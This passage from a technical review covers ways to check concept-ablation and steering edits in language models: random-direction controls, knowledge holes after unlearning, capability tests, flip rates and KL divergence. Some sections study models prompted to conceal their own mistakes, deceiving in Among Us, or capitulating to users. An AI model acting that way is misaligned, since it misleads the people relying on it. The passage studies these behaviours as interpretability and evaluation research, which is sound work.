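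With suppression, the error on each colour was roughly proportional to the square of its cosine similarity to red. The fit was very close (R² = 0.99), although Fraser and Wielopolski used a similarity calculated from hue, saturation and brightness in place of the cosine. The error follows this pattern because projecting red out of an activation of length one moves it by a distance of c, where c is its cosine with red. When the rest of the network is close to linear, the output moves in proportion to c, and the squared error is proportional to c². A colour at 60 degrees to red would have a quarter of red's error, and one at 80 degrees would have about 3%.

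Permanent removal caused damage that you wouldn't expect from this rule. The table shows the increase in mean squared error for some of the colours. The last column is for a second network, which the researchers trained to keep all other colours out of the red dimension.

| Colour | Suppression | Permanent removal | Permanent removal, red isolated in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
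| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Purple | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Permanently removing the red dimension harmed cyan, the opposite of red, as much as it harmed red. The first network evidently used that dimension for both colors. Suppression probably spared cyan because it acts only on activations that point towards red, so this is another edit that some inputs never trigger. A researcher who tested only suppression might have concluded that deleting the dimension would be safe.

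Isolating red fixed the problem in the network shown, which the researchers chose partly because its edit was the most selective. Across 60 training runs, selectivity was lower and less consistent for permanent removal (R² of 0.86 ± 0.15) than for suppression in the first network (0.95 ± 0.02). The method also requires someone to choose the concept before training, and the researchers haven't yet tested it on a language model. For existing models, the more useful lesson is to include opposites in the test, for example by checking how well a model handles questions about honesty after ablating deception.

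Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, tested neighbouring topics in language models. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, and whose answer isn't in the material to be forgotten. To find holes, they took keywords from the forgotten material and had a language model write harmless questions about them. If the material explained which substances to mix to make a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking.

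The researchers tried four unlearning methods. On a Mistral model, they tested LLMU and GAKL, which use gradient ascent, and NPOGD, which uses negative preference optimization. All three also include a term to preserve behaviour on other text. On Zephyr-7B, they tested RMU, which redirects activations. Another language model graded each answer from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete or nonsensical reply.

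| Method | Average grade on neighbouring questions | Neighbouring answers graded 1 after unlearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 7.3 to 3.5 | 38.5% | 53.5 to 51.2 |
| GAKL | 7.3 to 2.3 | 75.2% | 53.5 to 51.6 |
| NPOGD | 7.3 to 3.7 | 31.7% | 53.5 to 53.6 |
| RMU | 7.8 to 4.5 | 45.7% | 58.5 to 57.4 |

None of the original models' answers to these questions received a grade of 1. MMLU scores hardly changed for any method, but the unlearned models gave very poor answers to between a third and three quarters of the neighbouring questions. The RMU model could not give a coherent answer about how virology relates to medicine and other sciences.

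Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train another model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly, then kept only the questions with the worst answers. For RMU, 98.7% of the 75 remaining questions had answers graded 1. This confirms that such failures exist, since the original model's average grade on the same questions was 7.7, but it doesn't show how often the model fails in normal use. The 45.7% figure is more informative because the neighbouring questions didn't depend on the unlearned model's answers.

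Ko and colleagues didn't measure perplexity, so we don't know whether these models would pass a perplexity gate. The Qwen3-1.7B edit that spared the first token would pass easily, even though it changed 40% of the model's answers to single yes/no questions. Such a large change was unusual. *Written Once, Read Differently* reports that 16 of the 19 models kept at least 90% of those answers.

It can be hard to decide which topics are neighbours and which are part of the target. Filtering cut the RMU test from 1,000 questions to 105. Ko and colleagues think this is because the text to be forgotten came from biology papers full of harmless information, and the filter removed any question that this text could help answer. Someone who wanted the model to keep that harmless biology would count many of the removed questions as neighbours, and might find more damage.

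The damage can be hard to repair even after it is found. Ko and colleagues retrained the LLMU model on the questions it had failed. One version no longer gave any answers graded 1 on the neighbouring questions, but 90% of its replies to the forgotten prompts were harmful again. Another kept harmful replies down to 10%, but a new search found more failures, with 65.5% of the answers graded 1. Questions used for a repair are no longer held out, so the researcher needs new ones to test the repaired model.

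To use this method for concept ablation, researchers could write the questions before the edit and keep those the original model answers well. The list should include related topics, opposites, harmless uses of the same words, and some unrelated questions for comparison, though even a careful list will have gaps. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to models that also process images, using test prompts written by hand. Its tests focus on text, and it points out that removing images of weapons might also make a model worse at recognising tools or sports equipment.

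### Which check catches which failure

The checks overlap only partly, as the table shows.

| Damage | Loss on each held-out token | Repetition in generated replies | How often the edit acts | Questions about neighbouring topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few tokens become much less likely | Yes, if the text contains them | No | No | Only if the questions cover them |
| The model loops when it writes | No | Yes | No | Only if it also loops on these questions |
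| The held-out text never triggers the edit | No, because no loss changes | Only if the prompts trigger the edit | Yes | Only if the questions trigger the edit |
| A related concept is damaged | Only if the text covers it | Only if the model loops on that topic | No | Yes, if the list includes it |

Written answers to neighbouring questions are the most versatile of the four because they can reveal several kinds of damage at once. Multiple-choice questions are less useful here, since a model that picks the right letter may still be unable to write a coherent answer.

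## Comparing the edit with random edits of the same size

An edit can suppress a concept and keep the perplexity ratio low without being specific to that concept. The suppression score may be more sensitive to edits in general than the loss on ordinary text is. Suppose a small edit in any direction adds 0.03 nats to the loss on an ordinary token but 0.5 nats on each digit of a memorised phone number. The perplexity ratio is 1.03, which passes a gate at 1.05. But the log-probability of a ten-digit number, with one token per digit, falls by 5 nats, making the number about 150 times less likely. A researcher who made this edit along a supposed phone-number direction would report a success, though any other direction would have worked as well.

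In a random-direction control, the researcher repeats the edit at the same size and positions, but along a direction unrelated to the concept. If the random edit suppresses the concept just as much, the original result is no evidence that the chosen direction represents the concept.

### Amnesic probing

Researchers used such controls before SAEs became popular. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, an early language model, uses grammatical information when it predicts words. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from its activation, then projects out the directions the classifier relies on. INLP repeats these steps on what remains until a new classifier does barely better than always guessing the most common label. They then compared how often BERT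 predicted the right word after this removal with how often it did after removing the same number of random directions.

The unedited model predicted 94% of words correctly, a high figure because the words were visible to it in this version of the experiment.

| Information removed | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
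| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Types of name | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Ends of phrases | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The clearest results are for parts of speech. Removing the broad categories lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while random removal lowered it by only 4. Removing grammatical relations lowered it by 87 points, but random removal lowered it by 82, because each took away 738 directions from activations that contain only 768 numbers. A classifier could find the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information didn't lower BERT's accuracy, so a classifier's success doesn't show that BERT uses the information.

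Elazar and colleagues also tested whether INLP had removed more than the intended information. In this test, which they call a selectivity control, they gave the correct label back to the model as an extra input, retrained the final layer and checked whether accuracy recovered. After INLP removed broad parts of speech, accuracy recovered to 97.3%, which is above the original 94% because the labels and retraining also improve an unedited model by 3 to 4 points. After INLP removed grammatical relations, accuracy reached only 73.8%, so the edit must have destroyed something besides the labels.

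### The 2025 re-test

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these experiments and compared INLP with two less destructive methods. Mean projection takes the average activation for each label, subtracts the average for all the other labels and projects out the difference, so it needs only one direction per label. LEACE also uses few directions and provably removes all linear information about the label.

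| Information removed | INLP | Random | Mean projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

Each "Random" column gives accuracy after removing as many random directions as the method on its left. With INLP, random removal did more damage than the targeted edit in two of the three cases, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses the information. With mean projection and LEACE, the targeted edit always did more damage. Restoring the labels also worked better after these two newer methods than after INLP. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered to 97% after either of them and to 87% after INLP.

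The reversal for INLP probably comes from how the experiment counted directions. It removed 779 directions for grammatical relations, and 779 random directions would span all 768 dimensions and leave nothing. The classifiers' directions presumably overlapped and left a little behind. In a version of the 2020 experiment where INLP removed everything, accuracy was 4.67%, the same as for random removal here.

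Matching the number of directions can also make the control too weak. Removing k random directions from a space of d dimensions removes about k/d of an activation's squared length. For broad parts of speech, mean projection uses 12 directions, so its random control removes about 12/768, or 1.6%. The differences between label averages probably account for a larger share. The newer methods look much more precise, but part of their advantage over random removal could come from changing the activations more.

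### Privacy edits against matched controls

In their privacy experiments, Lee and colleagues matched the size of the change directly. They fine-tuned three models on invented medical notes, each ending with a patient's name, ID, phone number and email address, and trained an SAE at each of three depths in each model. For each type of data, they chose the feature whose edit most reduced the log-probability of ten patients' private text. They then tested that feature on 50 other patients, using nine prompt formats, including Korean and JSON.

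The edit and its control are

chosen feature: h′ = h + α · z · d

random direction: h′ = h + α · ‖z · d‖ · r

where α is −2, z is the feature's activity, d is its direction and r is a random direction of length one. At every token, both edits move the activation by the same distance. Neither does anything where the feature is inactive. The control also keeps the same r throughout a text, because the feature's direction doesn't change from token to token either. With a new r at each token, the pushes might partly cancel out.

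The selectivity ratio is the size of the chosen feature's effect divided by the size of the random direction's effect. Lee and colleagues calculate it for the log-probability per token and for a rank cost, which adds up log₂(rank) over the private tokens. If a token falls from the model's top choice to its eighth, the rank cost rises by 3 bits. A combination of model, layer and data type has to meet four requirements to pass. Applying them one after another to the published results gives these counts:

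| Requirement | Combinations left, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability falls by at least 0.3 nats per token | 17 |
| Rank cost rises by at least 1 bit | 14 |
| Selectivity ratio for log-probability is at least 5 | 2 |
| Selectivity ratio for rank cost is at least 5 | 1 |

The random control therefore ruled out most of the 17 apparent successes. In 8 of them, the random direction suppressed the private text more than the chosen feature did. The result doesn't depend much on the cutoff of 5, since lowering it to 2 lets only three combinations through.

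Only the edit for names at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B passed. It also did not lower accuracy on two medical exams or MMLU, where scores rose by at most one point. Lee and colleagues ran the same exams on two edits for names that failed, at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and accuracy fell by 12 to 34 points.

With 200 questions per exam, a loss of a few points in the Llama model could have gone unnoticed. The model started at 31% on PubMedQA, roughly what guessing among its three possible answers would give, so that score is almost no evidence of preserved ability. Three edits are also too few to establish that selectivity protects capability. The Llama edit may simply have been gentler, since a random edit of the same size did almost nothing to that model.

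### Directions from the same autoencoder

An isotropic direction, one drawn evenly from all possible directions, may be a poor comparison. In a space of several thousand dimensions, it will almost certainly be nearly at right angles to the directions along which activations normally vary. Lee and colleagues worried that moving activations in such an unnatural direction might disrupt the model more than moving them along a feature would, and make good features look bad.

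They therefore ran another control on four of the edits for names, replacing r with the directions of 20 other features from the same SAE. The table gives the change in log-probability per token.

| Edit for names | Chosen feature | Isotropic directions | Other SAE features, average | Other features that suppressed more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.001 | −0.007 | 0 of 20 |
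| Qwen, layer 18 | −1.38 | −0.88 | −1.04 | 2 of 20 |
| Llama, layer 8 | −4.57 | −1.97 | −6.60 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | −2.80 | −7.52 | −9.10 | 20 of 20 |

The worry was misplaced for these four edits. For each one, other SAE features disrupted the model more on average than isotropic directions did, so the isotropic control was too easy to beat. At layer 8 of Llama, the chosen feature had more than twice the effect of isotropic directions but a smaller effect than most of the other features. Ranking the edits in the table by log-probability alone would have put this one first and the only edit that passed last.

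### Problems with the selectivity ratio

For the Llama edit that passed, the selectivity ratio was about 1,995. The ratio is this large because the random effect was close to zero, around 0.0005 nats. Adding another 0.0005 nats to the random effect would have halved the ratio. Across the nine prompt formats, the ratio ranged from 423 to 3,791, although the chosen feature's own effect varied only about twofold. Dividing by the average effect of other SAE features instead would give about 150. All of these ratios support the same conclusion, but a ratio of 1,995 does not mean that the edit is ten times as selective as one with a ratio of 200.

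A tiny denominator can also make a useless edit look selective. One Qwen edit for patient IDs changed log-probability by only 0.014 nats and still had a ratio of 115. A Llama edit had a ratio of 13 even though it made the IDs more likely. The ratio doesn't depend on the sign of the effect, so Lee and colleagues need their separate requirements for the size and direction of the change.

Averaging can produce the same problem. If random directions lower the log-probability by 2 nats on half the prompts and raise it by 2 nats on the rest, their average effect is zero. The ratio is then enormous, even though they change the log-probability on every prompt. Something like this may have happened at layer 8 of Llama, where the ratio was 20.8 with JSON prompts and between 1.3 and 2.5 with the other formats. The random directions slightly raised the average log-probability on JSON but lowered it on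 every other format.

The result also depends on the strength of the edit, so a single ratio describes the comparison at only one strength. For the Qwen edit at layer 18, the chosen feature beat isotropic directions at strengths of −1 and −2 but did worse than them from −3 onwards.

It's safer to publish the effects themselves and count how many controls match the chosen direction. If k of n random directions suppress the concept at least as much, then

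p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

estimates how often a random direction would do so well. With none of 20, p is 1/21, or 4.8%. With 2 of 20, it is 14%. Three random directions could never give a value below 25%. Testing many edits makes a low value less impressive, since 36 useless edits with 20 controls each would produce about 1.7 results of 4.8% by chance. The passing Llama edit survives this objection because the other 20 effects had a standard deviation of only 0.014 nats, which puts the chosen feature about 75 standard deviations from their average.

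The comparison still favours the chosen feature in one way, because Lee and colleagues picked the best of several candidate features but didn't do the same for the random directions. A stricter control would be the random direction that is strongest on the first ten patients, tested on the other 50. This bias makes the 35 failures more convincing, because those features failed even though the comparison favoured them.

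Lee and colleagues also chose features by how often they were active just before the private text, a criterion that doesn't involve log-probability. They measured how much more likely the model was to output the original value than a substitute, then how much of that advantage remained after switching off a feature or making a random change of the same size. For 146 of 150 features, the amounts remaining after the two changes were within a factor of two of each other, which they count as indistinguishable from random.

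That test too easily counts a feature as indistinguishable from a random direction. Suppose switching off a feature removes 40% of the preference and the random change has no effect. The remainders are 60% and 100%, a ratio of 0.6, so the feature counts as indistinguishable. The published averages suggest that switching off a typical feature did very little, but the figure of 146 doesn't rule out a few moderately important features.

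### Suppressing one answer and producing another

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) set a harder test, in which the edit has to replace one answer with another. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and sorted the features that contribute to the answer into labelled groups, such as "Texas" or "Austin". To change the answer, they turned down the groups for one state and turned up those for another. Each control changed the same number of features in each layer as the edit did, but drew them from outside the labelled groups.

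| Question | Old answer gone, labelled features | Old answer gone, random features | New answer given, labelled features | New answer given, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Authors of books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Painters of paintings | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

Editing random features removed the old answer more often than editing the labelled ones in three of the four tasks, but it almost never produced the right new answer. Breaking any part of the computation can remove an answer, but it is very unlikely to produce a specific new one, such as Saint Paul, by accident.

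These results use one fixed strength. When Birardi and Paulo tuned the strength and the choice of groups for each pair, success on state capitals rose to 72.8%. They also tuned the strength for the random features, which is fair, but success there was only 0.7%. This is puzzling because the best of several attempts shouldn't score lower than the 4.6% for an average attempt. Both figures are still far below 72.8%.

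Their work also shows how a control can be contaminated. In a smaller test, they tried to make the model name Austin as the capital of 49 other states by turning up the 200 most influential Dallas features, regardless of their labels. An early version accidentally let the software use the labels to select subsets of these features, and it succeeded for 82% of the states. With the labels removed, the success rate fell to 2%.

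Concept ablation often gives researchers no specific new answer to test for, but they can sometimes predict more than the loss of the old one. For example, if an edit removes gender, "he" and "she" should become about equally likely in sentences where only the model's representation of gender favoured one of them. A generic disturbance could make both less likely without bringing their probabilities closer together.

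### Requiring unrelated text to stay the same

Another approach is to compare the chosen and random edits on text the edit should not affect. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (May 2026) looked for SAE features that detect grammatical errors. They tested six models on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, one correct and one not, covering 13 kinds of grammar. If a feature lowers the probability of incorrect sentences, removing it should make them more likely.

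They required a single layer to meet three conditions. Removing the features there had to raise the probability of incorrect sentences more than removing random features did. It had to leave correct sentences almost unchanged, with an average shift below 0.05 nats that didn't differ significantly from the shift under random removal. It also had to raise the probability of incorrect sentences relative to correct ones by more than the random edit did.

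Of the 78 combinations of model and kind of grammar, 59 met the requirement about incorrect sentences at a statistically significant level, but only one met all three requirements. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, removing the features raised the log-probability of incorrect sentences by 0.263 nats and of correct ones by 0.229, while removing random features changed each by about −0.02. The features clearly affect the model more than random ones do, but they seem to affect sentences in general.

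The formula for the requirement about favouring incorrect sentences compares the two sentences after the edit without subtracting their original difference, so the edited model has to prefer the incorrect sentences on average. The agreement features failed this requirement even though they raised the incorrect sentences by 0.034 nats more than the correct ones, compared with 0.001 for random features. More cases might have passed if the formula had subtracted the original difference, but the agreement features would still have failed overall because the correct sentences changed far more than the 0.05 allowed.

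### Ablating a rejected direction

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* uses a failed candidate direction as its control. The paper searches for a direction that is linked to capitulation, where a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects. A candidate passes if it separates conversations where the model gave in from those where it held firm with an AUROC of at least 0.70. AUROC is the chance of correctly ranking a random pair of conversations, one of each kind, so 0.5 is guessing.

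| Model | AUROC | Gave in before ablation | Change after ablation, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632, rejected | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710, accepted | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778, accepted | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

The researchers argue that ablation doesn't reduce capitulation just by disturbing the model, because the rejected direction had no effect. But the interval for that direction includes a fall of 4.8 points, as large as the positive result. The gap between the two Qwen models is 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.7, so chance could easily explain it. The control is slightly stronger evidence in relative terms, because a fall of 27%, as in the larger model, would have been 6.5 points in the smaller one, just outside the interval.

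The bigger problem is that the control was run on a different model. A 7-billion-parameter model could respond to random ablations differently from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The study had already shuffled its conversation labels 20 times to estimate the AUROC expected by chance. Ablating the directions fitted to those shuffled labels in Qwen2.5-7B would have been a much closer comparison, because the model, layers and method would have been the same.

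### What to match

The distance that the edit moves each activation is the most important thing to match, and a plain projection doesn't match it automatically. Suppose an activation has length 100 in a space of 4,096 dimensions and its component along the concept direction u is 10. Its component along a random direction r will typically be about 100/√4096, or 1.6. Projecting out u moves the activation by 10, while projecting out r moves it by only 1.6. The concept direction would probably do more damage even if it had no special connection to the score. A matched control uses

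h′ = h − (h · u) r

which moves the activation by 10 along r. This adds a component along r instead of removing one, so it may be less natural than the original edit. Running both versions would show whether that matters.

The control should also act on the same tokens and layers as the edit. If the edit spares the first token to protect perplexity, the control should spare it too. For SAE features, the control directions should come from the same SAE. For directions based on averages, recomputing the direction with shuffled labels gives a good control. Both edits should get the same prompts, software and amount of tuning.

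Keeping the concept out of the control is hard because other SAE features can respond to it under different labels. Including them would make a good edit look unselective. Excluding every feature active on the target text would be too strict, because the remaining features might have little effect on any text. Reporting each control separately helps, since one related feature among 20 would stand out.

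### What a selective result can't prove

If the chosen direction changes the score more than every random direction does, its effect is unusually strong, but the reason could still be something other than the concept. A direction that makes the model refuse would suppress phone numbers much better than a random direction. So would one that badly disrupts the first token, which is why an edit that passes this control still needs a perplexity gate.

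The direction might also represent something broader than the target. In three of the nine combinations of model and layer, Lee and colleagues' method picked the same feature for names, IDs, phone numbers and email addresses. Even if ablating that feature had had a larger effect than ablating any random direction, it would have been wrong to call it a name feature. A better test of whether a direction is specific to names is to ablate one found for another type of private data and check whether the model still produces names.

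## Capability tests and changes in the output distribution

An edit can be more selective than any random edit and still make the model worse at arithmetic or following instructions. The perplexity ratio is a poor guide to such losses, so researchers can test these abilities directly or measure how much the edited model's predictions differ from the original's, usually with KL divergence.

### One-token exams and long answers

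MMLU covers 57 subjects, and the model answers each question with only the letter A, B, C or D. In other tests, such as HellaSwag, software compares the probabilities the model gives to whole answers, so the model doesn't write anything. Both kinds are quick to run and easy to grade.

One-token exams can't detect problems that build up as the model writes. Suppose an edited model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token and never recovers. It would lose at most about one percentage point on a one-token exam, but only 13% of its 200-token answers would be free of errors.

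Tests with longer answers can reveal this. In GSM8K, the model works through a maths problem in several steps before giving a number. IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions, and MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions. In AlpacaEval, a judge chooses between two models' answers, so when the edited model is compared with the original, a win rate below 50% is a sign of damage.

### Honesty steering on Llama-3.3-70B

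Fluent writing doesn't guarantee good scores on capability tests either. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama-3.3-70B to conceal its own mistakes, then tried to restore its honesty by editing its activations. These edits strengthen a concept instead of removing one, but they can damage the model in the same ways.

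The comparison covers three methods that push activations along an honesty direction at one layer. The simplest adds the same vector at every token. Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) edits only tokens whose component along the direction is below a threshold, and sets that component to the same high value for all of them. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) uses the same threshold, but moves each token in proportion to how far its component falls below the threshold.

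Another language model graded the replies from 0 to 100 for honesty and separately for coherence, which covered fluency, structure and grammar. For each method, the researchers chose the setting that scored highest for honesty while keeping at least 90% of normal coherence.

| Method | Honesty | Coherence | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, told to be honest | 93 | 95 | – |
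| No steering, told to conceal mistakes | 24 | 94 | – |
| Same vector at every token | 75 | 89 | about −13 |
| StTP | 77 | 87 | −16.4 |
| StMP | 62 | 89 | −3.3 |

StTP's MMLU score fell from 82.2 to 65.8, but its coherence score of 87 was still above the required 85.5. Perplexity on the generated text would not have revealed this drop either. Herbster and colleagues measured how well the unsteered model, when told to be honest, predicted the first 50 tokens of each steered reply. The unsteered model's log-loss on StTP's replies was lowest near the setting where MMLU fell by 16 points.

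The loss happened because many tokens in ordinary text fall below Llama's honesty threshold, so StTP also edits exam questions that need no correction. It moves their tokens to 36 standard deviations above the average for honest replies. StMP moves tokens near the threshold much less. At the strength in the table, a token 0.1 units below the threshold moves by 0.8 units. On Qwen3.6-27B, StTP preserved capability under honesty steering, so the damage depends on the model as well as the method.

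StMP isn't clearly the better method, because it also restored less honesty.

The MMLU loss also casts doubt on another result in the paper. In the game Among Us, impostors win by deceiving the other players. When Herbster and colleagues steered the two impostors towards honesty, the other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP. They say neither method measurably reduces capability, so they attribute the increase to honesty. But StTP had lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points, and an impostor that plays badly also loses. The StMP result is better evidence that honesty made the difference.

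### Tests close to the concept

The average score on a broad benchmark can hide a serious loss in one subject. If an edit lowered accuracy in one of MMLU's 57 subjects from 80% to 25% and left the rest unchanged, the average across subjects would fall by less than one point. Testing that subject alone would show the full 55-point drop.

Concept ablation is most likely to harm abilities that share directions with the target, such as knowledge of neighbouring topics. After removing knowledge of bioweapons, a researcher might test the model on medicine, microbiology and ordinary chemistry. After removing deception, they could test whether the model still understands a story in which a character lies.

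General tests are still useful for comparison. If scores fall on subjects close to the ablated concept but hold elsewhere, the damage is probably local. If they fall by similar amounts everywhere, the edit has probably harmed the model as a whole.

### Changed answers at equal accuracy

Suppose a model gets questions 1 to 6 right on a ten-question exam. After an edit, it gets questions 1 to 4, 7 and 8 right. Its accuracy is still 60%, but it has lost two correct answers and gained two others.

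Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call these changes flips. The flip rate is the share of answers that change from right to wrong or wrong to right, which is 40% in this example. They compressed models in various ways and tested them on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. As they removed more of Llama2-13B's final layers, flips on MMLU rose almost linearly from the start, even while accuracy was unchanged.

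Gains and losses nearly cancel out, even though a model choosing among four options can spoil a correct answer in three ways and fix a wrong one in only one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the model's margin, the difference in probability between its first and second choices. On MMLU, Llama2-7B's average margin was 0.72 when it was right and 0.49 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. One type of 4-bit compression changed 12.8% of its correct answers and 19.9% of its wrong ones.

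For example, if the original model got 500 of 1,000 questions right, then at those rates 64 right answers would become wrong and about 100 wrong answers would change. If half of those 100 became right, that would add 50 right answers. Accuracy would fall by only 1.4 points, even though 11.4% of the answers had switched between right and wrong.

When some answers flip from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, the model hasn't necessarily lost ability, because its total score can stay the same. But Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models with many flips also wrote worse answers on MT-Bench. Concept ablation is also meant to leave everything except the target concept unchanged, so many flips on unrelated questions are a bad sign even if accuracy holds.

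Their flip rate leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Counting them would have raised the number of flips on MMLU by 43%. Researchers testing an ablation should probably count them, because the edit wasn't supposed to cause those changes either.

Gained and lost answers also make it easier to tell whether a drop in accuracy is real. If the model loses b correct answers and gains c on an exam with n questions, then

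change in accuracy = (c − b) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n

If a model loses 60 correct answers and gains 40 on a 1,000-question test, its accuracy falls by 2 points, with a standard error of 1 point. If the original accuracy was 60% and the researcher treated the two scores as coming from different sets of questions, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and the same drop would look like noise.

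Some answers flip for reasons unrelated to the edit. In work described in *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Blagojevich and Sunderland found that answers can change when researchers switch software, restart it or process questions in different batches. They therefore report only the flips beyond that background level. Researchers can estimate this level by rerunning the unedited model after a restart and with a different batch size. Answers are particularly unstable when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) found exact ties between the top two tokens at a median of 1.16% of positions, because the software rounded their scores to 16-bit numbers.

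### What KL divergence adds

An exam reduces each prediction to one answer, whereas KL divergence compares the probabilities of every token. If the original model gives a token v the probability p(v) and the edited model gives it q(v), the KL divergence at that position is

KL = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

Researchers average this over many positions. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise.

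The perplexity ratio uses the same logarithm, but only for the token that actually came next. If that token is y, its log-loss rises by ln(p(y) / q(y)). KL averages this quantity over all possible next tokens, weighted by the original model's probabilities. The expected rise in log-loss therefore equals the KL on text sampled from the original model, but the two can be very different on human text.

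Suppose there are only two tokens, "yes" and "no", and "yes" comes next both times.

| Position | Original: yes, no | Edited: yes, no | Change in log-loss | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6 | +0.69 | 0.33 |
| Average | | | 0.00 | 0.36 |

The perplexity ratio is exactly 1, even though the edit reversed the model's preference at both positions. KL values can't cancel out because they are never negative. For this reason, Dutta and colleagues recommend reporting KL alongside perplexity. When they compared each token's log-probability in WikiText-2 before and after compression, the changes looked roughly like random noise in both directions, which hardly affects the average.

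KL also includes changes in the probabilities of words that didn't come next. If the actual next word keeps a probability of 0.5 while two other words swap probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the log-loss doesn't change, but the KL is 0.42.

KL measures how much the predictions changed, whether for better or worse, so a high KL isn't always bad. A successful ablation should produce a high KL on text about the concept. Like perplexity, KL on fixed text can miss loops in generated text.

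### A cutoff of 0.1

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for directions that models use to judge whether simple statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" are true. When they projected out one of these directions, the model often answered "No" to true statements. To check for side effects, they measured KL on 200 prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They chose tasks, such as summarising or rewriting, that were unlikely to depend on disputed facts. They rejected any set of directions with a KL above 0.1, a cutoff from earlier work.

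The average KL ranged from 0.026 to 0.045 across four models. Yu and colleagues conclude that the edit doesn't significantly affect unrelated capabilities, but they didn't test those capabilities directly. They had also trained the directions to keep KL low on Alpaca instructions, so a low KL on more Alpaca prompts is weaker evidence, as it is when a method trains with a retention term.

It's also hard to know how much change a KL of 0.1 represents. Almeida Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with their originals and counted how often the most likely token changed. For a given model and text, the results were close to

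share of top tokens changed ≈ κ × √KL

where κ is a constant for that model and text. Across the 54 combinations of model and text, κ ranged from 0.13 to 0.57. A KL of 0.1 per token would therefore mean anything from 4% to 18% of top tokens changing. These were mostly compressed models, so the range could be different for concept ablation, but it's a good reason not to expect one KL cutoff to suit every model and text.

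The square root arises because halving the strength of a small edit cuts KL to about a quarter. The shift in the gap between the top two tokens only roughly halves, and so does the number of changed tokens. A researcher who lowers the strength until KL drops from 0.1 to 0.025 may therefore think only a quarter of the damage remains, when about half as many tokens still change.

Much of the variation in κ comes from averaging. Suppose every token in one text has a KL of 0.04, while in another text a quarter of the tokens have a KL of 0.16 and the rest have zero. Both texts average 0.04, but if the chance that a token changes is proportional to the square root of its own KL, the second text will have half as many changes.

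Total variation avoids most of this problem. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between p(v) and q(v), so moving 0.05 of probability from one token to another gives a total variation of 0.05. In Almeida Felicio's experiment, the share of changed top tokens divided by total variation had a median of 1.05, with 95% of values between 0.89 and 1.29. A total variation of 0.05 therefore usually meant that about 5% of top tokens had changed.

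Almeida Felicio also compared pairs of compressed models whose results came from different models and texts. The model with more changed tokens had the lower KL in 11% of these pairs and the lower total variation in 1%. Researchers can calculate both measures from the same probabilities, so they have little reason to omit total variation.

Both measures miss changes on questions that the test prompts don't include. For example, an edited model can have a very low KL on ordinary prompts and still give more false answers than the original model to questions about popular misconceptions.

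### Using KL to limit the damage

KL can also help researchers choose an edit. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, introduced a method called Capability-Preserving Neuron Steering, which multiplies each neuron's activation by its own number. A multiplier of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. The change for neuron j is proportional to

g_j / (F_j + λ)

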